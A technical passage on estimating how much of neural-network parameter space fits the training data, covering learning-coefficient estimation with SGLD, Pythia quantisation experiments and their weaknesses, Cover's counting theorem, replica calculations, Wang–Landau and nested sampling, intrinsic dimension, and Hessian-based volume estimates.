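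A Bayesian code averages over all parameter settings, and bits-back coding can imitate it. Its length has the same growing terms as the length of a two-part code. In the Boolean example, the two-part code needed extra bits to specify one function. The theorem implies that the number of extra bits doesn't keep growing with the amount of data.

The same trade-off can change which of two minima gives the shorter code as the number of examples, n, grows. Suppose one has λ = 10 and the other has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.001 nats per example. The first gives the shorter code until 0.001n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 527,000 examples. Beyond that, the second does, because its better fit shortens the code by more than its longer description lengthens it.

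The proof assumes that q belongs to the model, that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that the examples are independent. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues count each chunk of text of the model's maximum input length as one example. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and say that their framework doesn't yet explain what a model gains from fine-tuning. The theorem proves that a short code exists, but doesn't imply that a practical compression method comes close to it.

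An older experiment showed that large networks can often fit random labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence of compression, and the bits for the weights have to be counted. If the 50,000 ten-class labels in the earlier example are random, a network that reproduces them must store all 166,000 bits in its weights. Real labels can be coded in fewer bits only if they have some regularity, and an inefficient encoding of the network can cancel the saving. Storing a million weights at 32 bits each takes nearly 200 times as many bits as listing the labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier nevertheless showed experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits for the parameters are counted.

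### From volume to bits per weight

Quantisation is a simple way to compress a network by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. If neighbouring values are a distance h apart, the rounding divides parameter space into cells with volume proportional to h^d. Urdshals and colleagues argue, less formally than in the theorem, that the excess loss stays below ε if the cell around the trained network lies inside the region of low loss. They replace this requirement with one on volumes, that h^d should be at most V(ε). The number of values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so solving for its logarithm gives

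(λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits per weight.

Each halving of the tolerance should then add λ/d bits to every weight.

But a cell can have a smaller volume than the region of low loss and still not fit inside it. At ε = 10^−4, the strip in the second example is 0.02 wide and 2 long, so its area is 0.04. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the width of the strip. A whole cell fits only if h is at most 0.02. Each halving of ε then adds half a bit per weight, although the formula predicts a quarter of a bit.

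The formula is still wrong if rounding only has to land on a good setting, without the whole cell fitting. Suppose the excess loss is a1w1² + … + adwd², with the weights measured from their trained values, and rounding errors are spread evenly between −h/2 and h/2. The average excess loss is then (a1 + … + ad) × h²/12. To halve it, h must shrink by a factor of √2, which takes an extra half a bit per weight, however many of the coefficients are zero. If only 1% of the weights affect the loss, λ/d is 0.005, so the formula is wrong by a factor of 100.

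A more efficient code would use bits only for the weights that affect the loss, and its total length would grow by λ bits with each halving of the loss threshold. The learning coefficient λ therefore describes what a good code can achieve, while rounding all weights on the same grid can take far more bits.

### Estimating λ by noisy sampling

Since nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a large network, Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around their trained values w*. They sample settings w with probability density proportional to

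exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where L is the average training loss over n examples. The number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ sets how strongly it stays near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

We can see why this works by ignoring γ and supposing that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The amount of parameter space with excess loss close to x is then proportional to x^(λ−1). Multiplying by exp(−nβx) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ recovers λ. In a bowl, each direction contributes 1/2 to λ.

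The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small gradient step computed from a few training examples, adds a pull back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so the method is practical for large networks.

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator of the learning coefficient λ on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units, because Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values of λ for them. The estimates agreed closely with theory for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima found by gradient descent. When they trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a running average of past gradients) were all associated with lower estimates of λ and higher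 test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. No one knows the true values of λ for this network, so the experiment supports comparing estimates between similar runs but doesn't show that the individual estimates are accurate.

### The Pythia experiments

Pythia is a suite of public language models, all trained on the same text in the same order. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues used models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable.

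For each checkpoint, they moved all weights beyond a cutoff to that cutoff and rounded the rest to evenly spaced levels that include zero. They adjusted the cutoff to keep the loss after rounding as low as possible. They then looked for the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5, a limit they chose because the curves of loss against number of levels bend near there.

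To estimate λ, they used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. They ran four chains, each with 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 steps for those with at least a billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

The critical number of levels rose almost linearly with the estimate of λ over much of training. The linear fits had R² values of about 0.98 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fits cover selected ranges of checkpoints, and the plots show the omitted points in a paler colour. The quantisation algorithm failed at step 90,000 for the models with 14 and 70 million parameters, so that checkpoint is missing for those two models.

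They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models, with less regular results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the largest weight as the cutoff | Critical number of levels rises with λ̂, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorisation (replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones) | Models with higher λ̂ mostly need to keep more parameters, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model flattens late in training |
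| Noise proportional to each weight | Models with higher λ̂ mostly tolerate less noise |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation, perhaps because the weights themselves change in size |
| Pruning (removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps) | Curves too irregular for a comparison with λ̂ |

With methods other than pruning and uniform noise, checkpoints with higher estimates are mostly harder to compress. The association is therefore less likely to be an artefact of one rounding scheme, but these results don't yet show that the volume law explains it.

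### Does the straight line support the law?

Urdshals and colleagues say that their formula predicts the straight line. But the formula makes the number of bits linear in λ, and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with λ.

Linear and exponential relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range. If a quantity grows exponentially and triples over a range of evenly spaced λ values, a straight line still fits it with an R² of 0.98. The high R² values are therefore consistent with the formula but can't confirm its exponential shape. Plotting the logarithm of the number of levels over a wider range would be a better test.

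The tolerance of 0.5 is also very large for a law about the limit as ε goes to zero. If the loss is in nats, as is usual for language models, an increase of 0.5 raises the model's perplexity (roughly the number of plausible next words) by 65%. The theorem uses a tolerance of order 1/n, which is a millionth for a million examples.

At ε = 0.5, log2(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight. This is at most half a bit, since λ is at most d/2, but even a grid with only three values, one of them zero, takes 1.6 bits per weight. The paper's estimates of λ are in the hundreds, so for the largest model the formula predicts less than a millionth of a bit per weight. At ε = 1, it predicts zero bits for every network.

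The constant c, which the formula drops, probably accounts for the missing bits. If the loss becomes 16 times as steep in every direction, each weight needs 2 more bits, but λ stays the same. Dropping c also makes the prediction depend on units. The same tolerance is 0.72 when measured in bits instead of nats, which reduces the predicted number of bits per weight by more than half.

Comparing results at different tolerances would test the slope, because the constant cancels. Each halving of the tolerance ε should add λ/d bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues tried other tolerances and found qualitatively similar curves, but they don't report whether the spacing between the curves matches the formula.

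Another difficulty is that the estimate λ̂ rises steadily during training for most of the models, so it will correlate with anything else that rises during training. Plots of the critical number of levels against training step look much like those against λ̂. Comparing models of different sizes can't resolve this, because the sampler generally took smaller steps for larger models. The researchers restrict their comparisons to checkpoints of one model with the same settings.

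The two measurements are also closely related by construction, since both measure how much the loss rises when the weights are altered, by noise in the estimator and by rounding errors in quantisation. A model that is more sensitive to small changes will tend to score higher on both, whether or not its volume follows the law.

The settings make this worry more serious. By the estimator's definition, an estimate of 100 with nβ = 30 means the sampled networks' average loss was about 3.3 higher than the trained network's. That is more than six times the compression tolerance and far outside the region where the law is supposed to hold. With γ = 300, the pull back towards the trained weights is stronger than the pull of the loss in any direction where the excess loss is below 5w² at distance w. In those directions γ determines how far the samples spread, so the estimate depends on how steep the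 loss is, which should not affect λ.

The experiments are still a useful check on the estimator, because its output would not track compressibility so closely across several models if that output were mostly sampling noise. Urdshals and colleagues make a similar claim. They list as the main limitations that the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values. The evidence supports using λ̂ as a practical indicator of how compressible a checkpoint is compared with others from the same run. It gives much less support to the formula for bits per weight, and none to any particular value of B(ε).

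### Later checks of the estimates

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a more demanding test in *From Global to Local*. Their benchmark generates solutions whose learning coefficients are known exactly, including different kinds of solution in the same network. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest learning coefficient among all perfect solutions of each linear network, which is only a lower bound for any particular solution.

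The results depend on the sampler. Every sampler they tried had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions (those with the lowest λ), though it was accurate at more typical ones. Two versions with adaptive step sizes were more stable and ranked solutions more accurately, but they overestimated λ at typical solutions. Urdshals and colleagues used one of these two kinds.

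When its step size is too large, that version fails obviously, giving estimates far above the maximum possible value of d/2 or no number at all. Plain SGLD can instead give a plausible but wrong answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same difference in a small transformer, where no exact value was available.

They also explain why existing proofs that these samplers converge don't apply to deep linear networks with more than one layer. The proofs require the gradient of the loss to grow in a controlled way, and the loss of these networks breaks that condition. It is an open problem why the samplers still work locally. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) repeats the warning that convergence is not guaranteed, and provides an exact method for computing the learning coefficient when the loss is a polynomial in two parameters. This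 adds cases for testing future samplers, though very small ones.

The choice of temperature is also unresolved. In Watanabe's theory β = 1/ln n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. An nβ of 30 would be the theoretical choice for only about 150 examples. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers use other temperatures because SGLD behaves better with them. In principle the factor nβ in the estimate compensates for the change, but only if the volume follows the same power law at both scales. With the earlier loss 0.01w² + w⁴, sampling at a low temperature would give a λ of 1/2, while a higher temperature would give something closer to 1/4.

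The estimator also assumes that training has reached a minimum. If it hasn't, the sampler can find settings with lower loss than w*, and the estimate can be negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this can happen in practice, since stochastic training doesn't guarantee an exact minimum. The problem is worst for checkpoints from the middle of training, which include most of those in the Pythia experiments.

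*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) explores a way around this that uses the variance of the sampled losses. For a gamma distribution, the variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also recovers λ, without needing to know the loss at the minimum. But random measurement error in each loss adds to the variance. With nβ = 10,000, as in the paper's tests, an error with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 adds 1 to the estimate, so the method has to subtract the variance this error adds. The controlled tests use two very simple losses, u² and u²v², whose true coefficients are both 1/2.

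For networks with nonlinear units, the best checks would come from exact formulas or bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* derives upper limits for one class, and an estimate well above such a limit must be wrong. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive formulas for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, a typical solution has

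λ = K(d + p − 1)/2,

provided K isn't too large and some technical conditions hold. This is half the number of parameters, after removing one parameter per hidden unit for the freedom to rescale its weights.

A network with 194 inputs, 97 outputs and 100 hidden units has 29,100 parameters and a learning coefficient λ of 14,500, only 50 less than the d/2 of a bowl. For a special solution that effectively uses only ten distinct hidden units, λ falls to 1,450 if those units meet the same conditions. So a network with many redundant parameters can still have λ close to d/2, depending on the solution. The Pythia estimates are a few hundred for models with up to billions of parameters, which could be right only if almost every direction in parameter space were free. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list these values as unrealistic.

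## Measuring the solution fraction in small networks

The learning coefficient gives how fast B(ε) grows as the loss threshold falls, but not B(ε) itself. For small models we can estimate B(ε) directly, and for a linear classifier an exact formula gives the average size of a solution set.

### An exact count for linear classifiers

A linear classifier works like the one on the circle, but with N inputs and N weights. For each training point, a flat boundary through the origin separates the weight vectors that label it positive from those that label it negative. The boundaries for P points divide weight space into cells, and all the weight vectors in a cell give the points the same labels. If there are C(P, N) cells, the average cell fills a fraction 1/C(P, N) of weight space.

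Thomas Cover published a formula for C(P, N) in 1965. It requires the points to be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one point at a time. The new point's boundary cuts some cells in two and leaves the rest whole. The cells it cuts are the labellings that a classifier can produce while the new point lies exactly on its decision boundary. This condition uses up one weight, so there are C(P, N − 1) such cells, and

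C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

A single point can have two labels, so C(1, N) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

At P = 2N, the bracket contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients, which add up to 2^(P−2). The classifier can therefore produce 2^(P−1) labellings, half of all those possible, and the average one fills a fraction 2^−(P−1) of weight space. With ten weights, the count grows as follows:

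| Points | Achievable labellings | Share of all labellings | log2 of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 10 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 50% | 19 |
| 100 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^−18 | 41.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^−280 | 72.2 |

Cells differ in size, so the average of B(0) can differ from the value in the last column. The average is at least that value if every achievable labelling is equally likely. If a random weight vector from μ0 produces the labels, large cells come up more often and the average is at most that value. So a ten-weight classifier that fits 1,000 labels from a random classifier of the same kind scores at most 72.2 bits on average.

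### The typical volume

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the typical size of a cell for random points with random labels, letting N and P go to infinity with their ratio, α = P/N, fixed. She averaged the logarithm of the volume, which rare exceptions hardly affect. A simple average would not show the typical size, because each weight vector produces exactly one labelling, so the average fraction over all 2^P labellings is always 1/2^P. At P = 3N, a large classifier can produce almost none of the labellings, and this average comes entirely from the few it can produce.

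Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, so physicists use the replica method. For a whole number n, F^n is the probability that n independent draws from μ0 all fit the data. They find a formula for its average, then extend the formula to values of n near zero, where (F^n − 1)/n approaches ln F. The result depends on the overlap q, which is the cosine of the angle between two random solutions. For a large classifier, the typical value of ln F per weight is the minimum, over q between 0 and 1, of

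½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α × E[ln Φ(t√(q/(1 − q)))],

where t is a standard Gaussian variable and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x.

At P = N, the minimum lies near q = 0.585 and gives about 1.23 bits per weight. A classifier with 1,000 weights that fits 1,000 random labels therefore typically scores around 1,230 bits, whereas the logarithm of the average fraction gives 1,000.

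An overlap below 1 means that the solutions still have a finite volume, as *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) explains for a related problem. As α approaches 2, q approaches 1 and the typical number of bits per weight goes to infinity. The replica method isn't rigorous in general, but its critical value here agrees with Cover's count. For N = 100, a classifier can produce nearly all labellings of 150 points but fewer than one in a thousand labellings of 250. Just below P = 2N, Cover's count implies that a cell of average size takes about two bits per weight to specify, while the replica calculation gives many more for a typical cell, so a minority of large cells must hold most of the space.

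We can also require every point to lie at least a distance κ, called the margin, from the decision boundary. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) describes how the volume shrinks as κ grows, until only one solution remains. If each coordinate has standard deviation 1, a margin of 1 lowers the critical α from 2 to about 0.52. *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* extends Gardner's approach to networks with a hidden layer by grouping solutions according to how their hidden units respond to the training points.

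### Where random sampling gives out

These formulas need random data and very simple networks. For a particular network and data set, the obvious method is to draw settings from μ0 and count how many reach the threshold. When B is 33 bits, ten billion draws should contain about one solution. Estimating F to within about 10% takes around 100 solutions, so the practical limit is about 27 bits. If none of the ten billion draws succeeds, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that B is at least 31.6 bits.

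Faster computers hardly help with enumerating every setting of the weights. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with 100 binary weights. A computer that checked a new setting every nanosecond would need more than 10^13 years to check them all.

### Nested thresholds

We can reach much smaller fractions by splitting a rare event into a series of common ones. Choose thresholds ε1 > ε2 > … > εk, with the last equal to ε. Each solution set contains the next, so

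F(ε) = F(ε1) × P(L ≤ ε2 | L ≤ ε1) × … × P(L ≤ εk | L ≤ εk−1).

On the circle with three training points, for example, the factors are 7/8, 4/7 and 1/4, whose product is 1/8. For a network, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 settings from μ0, and set ε1 to the loss that the best tenth of them reach.
2. Start random walks from that best tenth. Propose small changes to the weights, reject any that take the loss above ε1, and accept the rest by a rule that keeps the samples distributed as μ0 restricted to S(ε1).
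3. Once the walks have moved far from their starting points, take 1,000 new samples and set ε2 to the loss that their best tenth reach.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches ε, and multiply the fractions.

Each level contributes log2 10, or 3.32 bits, so 301 levels reach 1,000 bits. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, the relative error of each fraction is about 9.5%. Because the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the error in the total is only about 2.4 bits.

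The method's weak point is its assumption that the samples are independent. Suppose a small region holds one part in 10,000 of S(ε1) but nearly all of the settings with much lower loss. A thousand samples will probably miss it, and if high-loss settings surround it, the later walks can't enter it. The method then gives far too many bits, and the error can't be detected from the results.

### Thermodynamic integration

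Another approach replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth weight, e^(−βL(θ)), that favours low loss. Z(β) is the average of this weight over draws from μ0. Physicists call Z the partition function, and statisticians call it the evidence. At β = 0, every setting has weight 1, so Z is 1. As β grows, high-loss settings contribute less.

For large β we can't estimate Z(β) by averaging over draws from μ0, because almost none of them contribute. But its logarithm changes at a rate that we can measure:

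d log Z/dβ = −E[L],

where the average is over settings with density proportional to μ0(θ)e^(−βL(θ)). Since log Z(0) = 0, integrating gives

log Z(β) = −∫ E[L] dβ, from 0 to β.

In practice, we run a sampler at several values of β, record the average loss at each, and estimate the area under the curve of average loss against β.

To get from Z to the solution fraction, note that every setting in S(ε) contributes at least e^(−βε) to the average. So Z(β) ≥ e^(−βε) × F(ε), or

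F(ε) ≤ e^(βε) Z(β).

The bound holds for every β and is tightest where the average loss of the samples equals ε. It can be close to the true score. If F(ε) = ε^100 for losses between 0 and 1, the true score at ε = 0.01 is 664 bits, and the best lower bound is just under 660 bits.

The guarantee holds only if the sampler works. If the sampler gets stuck at losses that are too high, the area comes out too large, Z too small and the number of bits too high. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, studied when this is likely to happen. They used a sampler that follows the gradient to propose long moves, on a network whose hidden units each receive a separate group of inputs. The low-loss region was spiky and could trap general samplers at high β when the network had barely enough weights to fit the data, but it was flat and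 easy to sample when the network had many more weights than it needed.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced a third method in 2001, for physical systems. It estimates the density of states, which is the amount of parameter space at each level of loss. Adding up this density below a threshold and dividing by the total gives F(ε) for every threshold at once. It works as follows:

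1. Divide the range of losses into bins, and give each bin an estimated log volume, s, of zero.
2. Propose a small change to the weights, such as flipping a few binary weights. Accept it with probability e^(s_old − s_new), or always if this exceeds 1.
3. Add a fixed increment to the s of whichever bin the walk is now in, even if it rejected the move.
4. When the walk has visited all bins about equally often, halve the increment, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when the increment is tiny.

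If the estimates were exact, the walk would spend equal time in every bin, since its preference for small bins would cancel their rarity. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that bin too often, which raises the estimate. The resulting volumes are correct up to a constant factor. For N binary weights, they must add up to 2^N, which fixes the factor if the walk covers the whole range of losses.

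Changing the rules during the walk complicates the usual proofs of convergence. Weigel (2024), in slides for a computational physics workshop, explains that an alternative proof works if the increment eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Mele and colleagues instead halve the increment whenever the visit counts look roughly equal.

### What density-of-states studies found

Mele and colleagues applied the method to linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, all with binary weights. They defined loss as the fraction of training examples misclassified. For random points labelled by another linear classifier, the density followed a Gaussian centred on 50% errors. For handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, the density fell almost linearly away from the centre. Networks with a hidden layer gave the same general shape. With C classes instead of two, the peak moved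 to 1 − 1/C, the error rate of random guessing.

Measuring only the middle of such a curve and extrapolating would be risky. If a random network got each of 100 labels right independently with probability 1/2, a perfect fit would score 100 bits, but the Gaussian that matches the middle of that distribution would give about 76.

Another set of experiments varied the data, using 60 points divided between two clouds in 41 dimensions. When the clouds overlapped, most settings got about half the labels right. When they lay far apart in opposite directions, the density had two peaks, one at no errors and one at all errors. If nearly all settings fell into these two equal peaks, about half would fit perfectly, so a perfect fit would score about 1 bit even though the classifier has 41 weights. Flipping some of the labels moved the peaks back towards the centre. Unequal numbers of zeros and ones also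 shifted the peaks for MNIST, but made no difference for random data.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied Wang–Landau sampling to small networks with continuous weights. Mele and colleagues later characterised a network's losses the same way and believed they were the first to do so. Zhang's task was to distinguish the two arms of a spiral from 40 training points. Zhang confined each weight to a range around zero and measured volumes as fractions of the resulting box, so the results convert directly into bits. The sampling used 32 billion proposed moves for each pair of training and test sets, and its increment shrank roughly as 1/n over 10,000 stages.

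Later studies used larger networks but did not measure the fraction on an absolute scale. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used a version of the method that moves through the weights by simulated physical motion. Pakman and colleagues used binary weights and divided the range of accuracies among four or six walkers, one per graphics processor. The ranges overlapped, so neighbouring walkers could exchange networks and the researchers could join the curves by matching the overlaps.

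| Study | Weights | Task | Does it give F(ε)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 116 to 258 continuous weights in the networks compared with training | Two-armed spiral, 40 points | Yes, within a box |
| Mele and colleagues | Binary, including a 784-weight linear classifier | MNIST images and synthetic points | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | 116 to over a million continuous weights | Regression and classification | No, only ratios of volumes |
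| Pakman and colleagues | 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights | 30 to 600 images | No, only ratios of volumes |

Pakman and colleagues measured only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-point range. Their aim was to find the most common test accuracy among perfect fits, and these networks are enough for that. But their measurements don't connect these networks to typical untrained ones, so we can't tell from them how many bits a perfect fit takes. As a check, they plotted four independent runs for one model with 30 training images.

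Sampling estimates volumes and also produces networks that we can examine. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared sampled networks with ones trained by AdamW, a version of Adam, on arithmetic with remainders. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task and the trained ones about 75%. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* used Wang–Landau methods to study why some networks start to generalise long after they fit their training data.

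### Why these methods stay small

Wang–Landau sampling is slow partly because it compares exact losses, which requires a pass over the whole training set for every proposed move. Ordinary training can estimate a gradient from a few examples. Pakman and colleagues' walkers made about 1.5 million moves an hour. Their slowest run, with the wider network and 600 images, took 645 hours, or nearly 27 days.

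The number of steps also grows quickly with the number of bits. If each move changes the log volume by about one bit, a random walk takes roughly B² moves to cross B bits. Crossing 100 bits takes 10,000 moves, but crossing a million bits takes 10^12, which would take one of those walkers 76 years. Using more walkers with narrower ranges would reduce the time, and nested thresholds avoid the random walk's back-and-forth movement. But the earlier estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model by current standards, was 1.2 billion bits. If each nested threshold kept a tenth of the previous volume, reaching that would take 360 million levels.

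Even with unlimited time per step, a walk may fail to find all the solutions. In simple models with binary weights, typical solutions can be isolated and far apart, which *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) compares to the holes on a golf course. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) gives evidence that learning becomes hard in such models when a large connected cluster of solutions disappears. Equal visit counts across loss levels don't rule out missed regions, because a walk can visit every level without visiting every region at that level. Agreement between independent runs is better evidence, though all the runs could miss the same region.

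### Hitting the solution set with a subspace

Random subspaces offer a cheaper way to probe the solution set. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced the following test. Choose a random starting point θ0 in a space of D parameters and a random D × d matrix M, then train only the d numbers z in

θ = θ0 + Mz.

This is repeated with larger and larger d until the network does about as well as with full training. The smallest d that succeeds is the intrinsic dimension. The paper often counts 90% of the performance of full training as success.

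Their toy problem has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten equations leave a flat set of solutions with 990 dimensions. A random ten-dimensional subspace has ten unknowns, just enough to solve the equations, and the measured intrinsic dimension was 10.

A random point does much worse. If each parameter has a standard Gaussian distribution and every sum must be within 0.1 of its target, B is about 72 bits. If every sum must be within a millionth, B is about 239 bits, and if the sums must be exact, B is infinite. The intrinsic dimension for an exact solution is still 10. A subspace contains infinitely many points, and gradient descent searches among them, whereas a single draw from μ0 has to satisfy every equation by luck. (The reverse can't happen. If a random starting point is likely to be a solution, any subspace through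 it is at least as likely to contain one.)

Counting dimensions isn't enough when the solution set is solid. A ball has as many dimensions as the space around it, so the count would suggest that a subspace of dimension zero can hit it. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* instead uses the Gaussian width, which measures how far a set extends in a random direction. For a set S,

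w(S) = ½ E[max over x and y in S of g · (x − y)],

where g is a vector of D independent standard Gaussian variables. The paper projects the solution set onto a unit sphere around the starting point, which keeps only the directions in which solutions lie. A theorem that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 then implies that a random subspace very probably misses the set if its dimension is well below D − w².

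For a ball of solutions, we can check this with ordinary geometry. Suppose the ball has radius 0.9R and its centre is a distance R from the starting point, in a space of D = 1,000,000 dimensions. A random d-dimensional subspace through the starting point passes within about R√(1 − d/D) of the centre. It hits the ball when this distance is less than 0.9R, so d must be above 190,000. The Gaussian width gives the same threshold, D − w², because w² is about 0.81D.

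A subspace with 200,000 dimensions therefore almost certainly hits the ball. But if μ0 is uniform over a ball of radius 2R around the starting point, a single draw hits the solutions with probability only 0.45^1,000,000, or about 1 in 2^1,152,000. In many dimensions, a set can span a wide angle as seen from the starting point and still fill a negligible share of the volume.

The intrinsic dimension also depends on the starting point. Moving that point 5% closer to the ball's centre lowers the required dimension from 190,000 to about 102,000, although the solution set and its volume stay the same.

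Researchers still use the test. In one example from *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to solve a physical equation reached the same loss in a random ten-dimensional subspace as with all their parameters, but took longer. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) warns that the measured value depends on the tolerated loss and on the optimiser, which can fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. In its experiments, networks often reached low loss with fewer adjustable numbers than a random subspace needed when most of their weights were removed and the rest retrained.

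## Estimating the volume around one trained network

Sampling methods take too long to find solutions when a network has millions of weights, but training has already found one. Researchers can start there, move the weights in various directions, and record how far they get before the network becomes noticeably worse. They use these distances to estimate the local volume, which is the size of the region around the trained network where performance stays about as good.

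If every setting in the region meets the loss threshold ε, the region's score in bits is an upper bound on B(ε). For example, if such a region fills 1/2^1,000 of parameter space, B(ε) is at most 1,000 bits. This doesn't show that solutions are rare, because the rest of the solution set may be far larger, and B(ε) could be only 10 bits.

The region around one trained network leaves out the equivalent networks made by reordering its hidden units, which we can count. Pythia 31M has six layers with 1,024 hidden units each, according to the configuration reproduced in *pythia-31m (fp32)*, so the units within a layer have 1,024! equivalent orderings. If the regions around the reordered networks don't overlap, counting them all lowers the score by about 52,600 bits, which is negligible next to the estimate of 1.2 billion bits for this model. Solutions that compute other functions may matter far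 more, and nobody knows how to count those.

### Similar loss or similar behaviour

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures the volume of the region that we can reach from the trained network in straight lines without a chosen cost exceeding a cutoff. Mathematicians call such a region a star domain. The cost can be the loss or the average KL divergence, over a set of inputs, between the trained network's output probabilities and the altered network's.

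Two networks that make equally many mistakes on different examples have the same loss, but the KL divergence between them may be large. A region of low loss therefore includes other good networks nearby, while a region of low KL divergence includes only networks that behave almost the same as the trained one. This makes the number of bits for the low-KL region closer to the code length of the trained function, which includes the H bits needed to choose among solutions.

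A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a similar loss either. Suppose the trained network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.001, and an altered network gives it 0.00001 and scales up the other probabilities in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.004 nats, but the loss on that word rises by 4.6 nats. The number of bits for a KL region is an upper bound on B(ε) only if ε is high enough to include every network in the region.

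Scherlis and Belrose use KL divergence in their experiments mainly for practical reasons. It needs no labels, and it is zero at the trained network, so they can apply it to a network partway through training. With loss, the cutoff has to be above the network's own loss, or any step that increases the loss would exceed it.

### The Hessian formula

If the loss is shaped like a bowl around the trained network, its curvature gives the volume directly. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues h1, …, hd are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. Moving a distance x along direction i raises the loss by h_i x²/2, so the loss has risen by ε at a distance of √(2ε/h_i). These distances are the half-lengths of the axes of an ellipsoid with volume

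V = ω_d × (2ε)^(d/2) / √(h1 × h2 × … × hd),

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For the earlier loss w1² + w2², both curvatures are 2, and the formula gives the correct area, πε.

A single flat direction makes the product of curvatures zero and the volume infinite. Leaving out the flat directions is no solution, because we would then be comparing, say, a length in one network with an area in another. It is better to weight the volume by the initialisation distribution. Suppose the minimum is at the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and we replace the sharp edge of the region with a smooth weight, e^(−excess loss/ε). The score is then

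½ log2(1 + h1σ²/ε) + … + ½ log2(1 + hdσ²/ε).

A flat direction now adds nothing, and one where hσ²/ε is a million adds 10 bits.

The full Hessian of Pythia 31M would have about 9 × 10^14 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The Hessian also measures curvature only at the minimum, and the loss can rise faster or slower further out. With the earlier loss 0.01w² + w⁴ and a tolerance of 0.1, the Hessian implies that w can move by 3.16, but it can actually move by only 0.56. Each such weight makes the score 2.5 bits too low.

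### Radii in random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, measured the distances directly:

1. Choose a direction u at random, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the loss reaches the cutoff, and record the distance, r(u).
3. Repeat for many directions, and average r(u)^d.
4. Multiply the average by ω_d.

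This gives V = ω_d × E[r(u)^d]. A narrow cone that contains a fraction p of all directions has volume p × ω_d × r^d out to a distance r, and adding up the volumes of the cones gives the formula. The region doesn't have to be an ellipsoid.

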